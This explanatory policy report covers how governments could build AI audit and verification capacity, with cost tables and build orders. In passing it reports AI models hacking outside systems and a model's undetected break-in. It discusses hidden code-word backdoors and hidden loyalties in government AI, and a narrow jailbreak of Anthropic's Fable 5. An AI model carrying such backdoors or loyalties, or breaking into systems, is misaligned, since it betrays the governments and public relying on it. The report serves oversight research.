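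Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should be a force for good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has offered other countries the institute's expertise.

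The guardrail on independent experts could make it much easier for friendly states to recognise each other's audits, especially if the standards specify what access an auditor must have. The compact would do less to reassure a rival, because the announcement includes no way for one government to check another. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico report, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Britain may therefore be asking other countries to accept outside checks that British law doesn't yet require.

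### The sceptics' case

Experts disagree about whether the hardest parts are possible. The UN board collected estimates of what it would take to build hardware that could prove to a rival state what a chip has done, and they ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, partly because their approach can work without new chips. But they admit that many questions remain about the cost and difficulty of putting equipment on network cables at scale.

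The sceptics' best technical argument is that a state could hide enough chips to train a dangerous model, so strict checks on its declared chips may only give other countries false confidence. Koopmanschap and Barten offer a partial answer. If an agreement tracks every new chip from the factory, inspectors need to find only the chips that a state hid before it joined. Those chips will age and break, and the state couldn't easily replace them. This answer is strongest if the agreement starts early, while few chips are untracked, and it weakens as better algorithms make old hidden chips more useful.

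Some sceptics doubt the tests more than the hardware. Even a perfect attestation that a model passed a test is useless if the test is bad, and MIRI itself considers the science of evaluation to be at an early stage. Early agreements could avoid this problem by limiting what inspectors can measure, such as the number of chips or the size of a training run. But these are only rough guides to danger, and a country could obey such a limit and still produce a model that helps people make weapons.

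A further political objection is that neither government wants limits. Cankaya and colleagues quote the US vice president, JD Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and said he didn't know, because China might carry on. Good verification would weaken that reason, since it could show whether China had stopped, but it wouldn't sway a leader who wants to win the race whatever China does. The US government also faces some pressure in the other direction. On 28 July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked it to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

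An article in War on the Rocks draws a warning from the nuclear test ban of 1963. Negotiators had wanted to ban all tests, but they left out underground ones, which would have required intrusive inspections. An AI treaty could likewise cover large, visible data centres and omit the secret military work that worries each side most. The 1963 treaty was still worth having because it stopped its signatories from testing in the open air. Verification of underground tests later improved. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and in 1990 a treaty limiting the size of underground tests came into force with provisions for on-site measurement. That was 27 years after the original ban, and anyone negotiating over AI can expect to have far less time.

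## Whether governments should give audit capacity priority

In 1959, four years before the test ban, the Pentagon's research agency began Project Vela to work out how to detect nuclear explosions from a distance. It launched its first satellites about a week after the treaty took effect. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want a similar American programme for AI. The argument for giving audits priority is a broader version of the same idea:

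1. Laws, public purchasing, insurance and treaties all need trustworthy facts about AI systems.
2. The methods, staff and secure facilities that produce those facts take years to build.
3. Only states can compel access, share classified knowledge and negotiate with rivals.
4. States should therefore build this capacity before a crisis.

### How well the premises hold up

The first premise holds better for some decisions than for others. A hospital can test a transcription tool on its own recordings before buying it, but a ministry can't easily test an advice model for hidden loyalties. An insurer that can't tell a well-protected model from a badly protected one has to charge both developers the same or refuse to cover either. Liability law can work without an audit, because a court can order a company to hand over its records after an accident. The premise is strongest for treaties, because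 a government has to decide in advance whether to trust a rival that may be hiding something.

The second premise is only partly true, because testing teams can grow quickly. Britain's AISI was founded in 2023 and had more than 100 technical staff two years later. Hardware for checking a rival is much further behind. Fist and colleagues say that barely 50 people worldwide work on AI verification, even by some optimistic measures, and that none of the technology is mature. Laws are slow too. Illinois signed its audit requirement into law in July 2026, but it doesn't take effect until 2028.

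The third premise is too strong on access. A big customer or an insurer can refuse to deal with a developer that won't open its records, and several developers have voluntarily given evaluators access. But only a state can compel a developer to open its records if it would rather lose the customer or insurer. States also control classified knowledge, such as what intelligence agencies know about groups seeking biological weapons, and only they can sign treaties.

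These arguments support the view that governments should provide the legal powers, classified information and diplomacy that nobody else can, and pay for research that has no commercial buyer. They don't show that civil servants should do most of the auditing. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, partly so that the system doesn't depend entirely on governments having enough expertise and acting fast enough.

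### Carl Shulman's case

The researcher Carl Shulman gave governments a more direct reason in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit. Governments will want to use AI advisers themselves. If an official asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and gets an answer that suits OpenAI, the official can't tell whether the advice is honest.

Shulman expects honest advice from AI to be extremely valuable. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, an AI adviser could have told leaders which delays were holding up a vaccine and how each choice would affect their chances of re-election. But leaders would benefit only if they, or people they trusted, could verify that the adviser was honest.

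In Shulman's argument about **coups**, democracies survive because parties that lose elections expect decent treatment and another chance to win, so they accept the result. Like Forethought, he worries that AI could replace the soldiers who would refuse to join a coup. He therefore wants military and police AI to refuse illegal orders and to resist illegal reprogramming, since a plotter could otherwise reprogram it to obey. He also wants several political factions to audit these systems together and approve their motives by a large majority, and he wants courts to be able to review violations very quickly.

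He also worries that a contractor such as Google or Microsoft could hide a code word in the army's AI systems that would make the army work for the company. A saboteur at Boeing would have much less to gain, because a hidden flaw in an aircraft can't be used to take over a government.

Shulman thinks the hardest time for treaties will be early on, when one country is well ahead. The country behind can't assess the leader's model properly, and the leader won't hand over the weights because they are a large part of its bargaining power. Even full disclosure might not be enough, since programmers have hidden deliberate flaws in open-source software, and Russia and China can't find every weakness in Windows. More records still help, because each is another place where a cheat might make a mistake.

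Shulman suggests that a weaker country could partly get around the gap by having its own AI cross-examine the stronger country's model, since checking an argument is often easier than finding it. If the rules of evidence were strict enough, even a more capable model might be unable to lie without being caught.

A government that uses AI needs to know whom the AI serves, so this case for audit capacity doesn't depend on any new law. Shulman says governments should want the ability to find out "almost regardless". But he also said in 2024 that nobody could reliably find hidden loyalties, and the audit experiments since then have not changed that. His argument therefore supports research, and caution about relying on AI, more than it supports issuing certificates now. Requiring joint approval by the parties could also end in deadlock. The US Federal Election Commission, one of his models for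 cross-party supervision, often splits evenly between the parties and has sometimes had too few members to act.

### False confidence and frozen standards

A bad audit can be worse than none. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important risks or protect AI companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law on hiring software. The law seems to have been too narrow to change much. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18.

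An audit can do harm by leading a government to rely more heavily on a model. Suppose that 10% of models have a serious hidden flaw, and that passing an audit lowers the chance to 6%. If a ministry uses an unaudited model for 100 sensitive jobs, on average 10 jobs are exposed to a flaw. If a clean audit persuades it to use the model for 200 jobs, the average rises to 12. In this example, the audit increases exposure if it leads the ministry to use the model for more than 1.67 times as many jobs (10 divided by 6).

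However, many officials already rely on AI without any audit. If the ministry in the example was going to use the model for 200 jobs anyway, an audit would cut the number exposed from 20 to 12. Auditors can also reduce the danger by stating what their conclusion doesn't cover, but a minister in a hurry may read only the word "passed". Governments should therefore decide in advance which uses to permit at each assurance level.

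A related worry is that early rules will preserve bad methods. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that practitioners should develop standards through experience, and that government licences tend to become rigid and protect established companies from new ones. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) warns that acting too early can entrench policies that don't work, but that waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks. California's SB 53 is meant to avoid both problems by letting companies design their own safeguards, requiring them to disclose evidence, and giving public bodies some power to check it.

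AEI's objection applies much more to licences than to training testers or buying equipment, because a government can still use trained testers and equipment when test methods change. But an institute that has spent five years on one kind of test will be reluctant to admit that the test no longer works. Expiry dates for tests would help, as would a standards board willing to drop outdated ones.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

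The power to approve models also gives a government leverage over their makers. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, warns that if a company can't sell a model until the White House clears it, an administration can demand concessions, possibly including some over what the model may say. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could stop a model without a formal approval system.

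President Trump's order of 2 June did not create a compulsory licence, and according to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress. Ten days later, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the directive the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

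The US government and Anthropic disagreed about the reason for the directive. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official thought the company had damaged the government's trust by how it handled vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the method was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. The company, which had an obvious interest in making the problem sound small, said this had turned up a few minor, known flaws and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. It added that the US government, Britain's AISI and others had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards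 before the launch.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying such limits shouldn't "become the long-term default", and warns that they could help Chinese competitors. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that a supposedly voluntary programme had become compulsory in practice.

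Some critics suspect a political motive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* points to the administration's long dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* raises the same suspicion, but says the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

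Auditors could have settled much of the factual dispute in a few days by giving the same code to Fable with the jailbreak and to GPT-5.5 without one, then comparing the flaws each model found. If Fable had found no flaws that GPT-5.5 missed, the jailbreak would have been a poor reason to withdraw Fable. If it had found serious ones, Anthropic's account would have been wrong. The government could still have ignored the result, but doing so without an explanation would have been harder.

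The episode is therefore a good argument for independent auditors and against letting one department both judge the evidence and impose the penalty. The American testing centre, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow only temporary restrictions, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic also supports a legal power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and fair.

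Secrecy makes abuse easier. The administration reportedly finished its framework for frontier models in early August but didn't publish it. The Center for American Progress points out that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuse the other. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments, which matters a great deal to any country that hopes to test American models itself.

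### Models that anyone can download

If an auditor finds a flaw in Fable 5, Anthropic can fix it for every user. A developer that has published a model's weights can't do this, because people keep their old copies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right points in the supply chain. Chips might be one such point. Fist and colleagues cite a White House claim that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips it used through cloud services in Thailand. American law may also limit what the government can do. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

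Audits can't stop someone from misusing a downloaded model, but they can give warning. Fist and colleagues estimate that Chinese and downloadable models are about eight months behind the best American ones. They expected models as capable as Mythos to be widely available to Chinese organisations by the end of 2026. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April. If a thorough public account of its hacking abilities had been published then, banks and hospitals would have known roughly how long they had to repair their software.

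Published weights are also easier to audit in one respect, because a government laboratory can download the model, fine-tune it and study its internals without asking permission. But it can't see the training data or the developer's records unless the developer shares them. The best time for an audit is before publication, while the developer can still decide to keep the weights private.

Governments also need to spend money on defences that work whichever model an attacker uses. Fist and colleagues propose $80 million a year for an American early-warning system that would look for new pathogens in travellers, waste water and hospitals, and almost the same amount for CAISI. The early-warning system would probably do more good than the CAISI funding against a disease that someone made with a downloaded model.

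### Cheaper ways to make AI safer

Audits cost small companies proportionately more. An audit at the moderate assurance level costs at least $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year and 5% for one that earns $20 million. Illinois deals with this by exempting smaller developers. A better solution is to base the audit requirement on what the model can do and have a public fund pay for the audit when the developer is small.

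Another option is to let companies police themselves, as the White House accord largely does. Companies know their systems best and can change procedures quickly, but news on the accord's first day gave reason to doubt this approach. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that the New York Times reported that day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Anthropic's chief executive, who signed the accord, called it only "a start". *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* adds that other high-stakes industries learned from failures such as Enron not to rely on companies to police themselves.

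**Liability** costs the government little and rewards companies for finding dangers that no regulator thought of, but it works badly for the largest risks. Shulman puts the damage from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion. A developer that caused an outbreak on that scale could pay only a small part of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it much less than the danger warrants. Victims might also be unable to prove which model an attacker used.

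**Incident reporting** is the strongest competitor to audit capacity for additional government funding. The US policy director of LawAI, a legal research institute, says that voluntary reporting has proved insufficient and that governments need mandatory reporting and the ability to investigate serious incidents. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, including those that involve internal use.

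A company can report only the incidents it notices. Anthropic took until August to find a January break-in by one of its models. Reports also come only after something has gone wrong. It would still make sense to start with incident reporting, because it needs few staff and the reports show auditors where to look. There is no good estimate of how much harm reporting or auditing prevents per dollar, so no one can rank the two with confidence.

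### Which proposals to use

Brundage and colleagues make eight recommendations. They arrange them by problem, so the list is not an order in which to carry them out:

1. Companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for independent research on the quality of audits.
2. Policymakers create a non-profit body to oversee auditors, with government approval of its standards and power to withdraw accreditation.
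3. People who work in AI evaluation set up an accreditation scheme with several grades and specialities.
4. Policymakers and developers protect researchers and auditors who act in good faith from legal action, provided that they follow established practice.
5. Governments quickly answer insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and say what cover public suppliers must have.
6. Governments require audits when they buy AI, with stricter rules for areas such as health and defence.
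7. Philanthropists, governments and developers fund research to make the two highest assurance levels feasible and affordable.
8. The leading developers run early trials of those levels with auditors and governments.

The fifth and sixth would cost a government very little and would increase demand for audits. The increased demand is also a reason not to rush the sixth. If a defence ministry required moderate-assurance audits from every supplier next month, there would be too few auditors, and the ministry would have to grant exemptions or accept shallow work. It could instead announce that the requirement will start in two years, which would give audit organisations a reason to hire.

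Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, set five tests for their 23 policies. A policy should target only work that could cause serious, irreversible harm, and barely slow the spread of existing AI. It should cost little or bring clear benefits even if AI never automates AI research. It should not put cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

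About two-thirds of the list would help with audits or verification, and most of those policies pass the tests fairly easily. Others are harder to call low-regret. The list includes US cooperation with China on verification and also tighter US chip controls, which could increase the American advantage in computing from about 10 times to over 100 times. Fist and colleagues argue that a bigger lead would provide time and bargaining power, but Chinese officials might well conclude that the offer to cooperate was insincere.

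### A build order for a large state

These costs are for the United States. The staffing figures for access powers and auditor oversight are rough calculations from the CAISI proposal, which comes to about $457,000 per person.

| Step | What to build | Cost | Useless without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | A testing institute of 184 people, some of them based inside developers | $84 million a year | Access to models and records |
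| Access powers | A legal right to see models, logs and staff; compulsory incident reports; a quick appeal to a court | About $5 million a year for 10 people | Staff who can understand what arrives |
| Research on stronger methods | Hardware on which teams can build and attack verification devices | Tens of millions of dollars for a test cluster | Skilled attackers who get rewards for breaking the devices |
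| Secure facility | A small data centre that can keep out foreign intelligence services | $37 million to $50 million for a pilot; $277 million to $345 million for a full version | Frontier models to test in it, and staff with security clearances |
| Auditor oversight | Inspectors who rerun tests and can bar bad auditors | About $9 million a year for 20 people | Enough auditors to replace any that it bars |
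| Pilots with other states | Practice agreements, first with allies and then with rivals | Small at first, if the pilots share the test cluster | A way to look for undeclared data centres |

If the test cluster costs between $20 million and $50 million, the first year would cost roughly $155 million to $200 million, excluding the foreign pilots. About half of that would go to the institute, whose budget would be close to what Britain's AISI already receives. Fist and colleagues call it a minimum, and expect managing a real surge in automated AI research to take substantially more.

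Hiring and work on the access law should start at the same time, because legislatures are slow and good testers are scarce. Fist and colleagues want CAISI to have a direct line to a senior official. This would help warnings reach someone who can act on them, but it could also expose the institute to more political pressure. A second team that reports to the legislature would reduce that danger and follow Shulman's advice to involve rival factions. At the same average cost per person, a team of 15 would need about $7 million a year.

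Research should also start in the first year, since it will probably take the longest. One of the better proposals is a competition in which national institutes or companies each get a small computing cluster, sign mock agreements and try to cheat. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that someone else had broken one. Countries would then learn which devices fail before relying on them. The next step could be to build a data centre that combines the surviving devices.

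The secure facility can wait until the institute has staff to run it. Auditor oversight should be ready by January 2028, when the Illinois audit requirement begins. Otherwise, the first compulsory audits will set the standard for later ones before anyone has checked their quality.

The last step depends heavily on intelligence agencies. Fist and colleagues want these agencies to track foreign data centres and chip supplies to find undeclared sites. Early pilots can begin without this. The United States and China could use their new dialogue to agree on which checks they might accept, and test a few of them on equipment that contains no secrets.

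### A build order for a small state

A country of five million people can't do all of this and doesn't need to. A team of 15 would cost about $7 million a year at the American cost per person, and probably less where salaries are lower. A modern AI server would add several hundred thousand dollars.

1. **Start with reports and purchasing.** Three people could collect incident reports and write the terms on which ministries buy AI. The terms should require a supplier to share its audit reports and to say when a conclusion expires. They achieve little unless ministries are willing to turn down a supplier.
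2. **Test the models that the country uses.** Eight people could examine downloadable models on the country's own server, and try commercial ones in the local language on real ministry tasks. Larger institutes may never do this. The tests are useless if nobody repeats them when a model changes.
3. **Borrow access.** The country could send two people to work at a larger institute. It could also act through a bloc such as the European Union, because a developer can afford to leave one small market but not a whole continent. Borrowed access is worth little if the staff can't bring their findings home.
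4. **Join the pilots.** The last two people could take part in joint tests and learn how other countries' auditors work. Without that knowledge, the country can't judge which foreign audits to accept.

European countries could also share the cost of training private auditors. The European think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office and member states to support these auditors with grants and competitions, and to consider expanding their own testing institutes. France already has one, and Germany recently set one up, according to LawAI.

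A small state should leave the secure data centre and the accreditation of auditors to larger countries or a group of neighbours. It may have more influence over verification, especially if it hosts large data centres. Fist and colleagues note that American and Chinese developers both use a great deal of computing in third countries, so an agreement that ignored those sites would miss much of what it needed to cover. The host country could let inspectors count the chips and install meters, but it would need to include that right in the data centre's permit before construction began.
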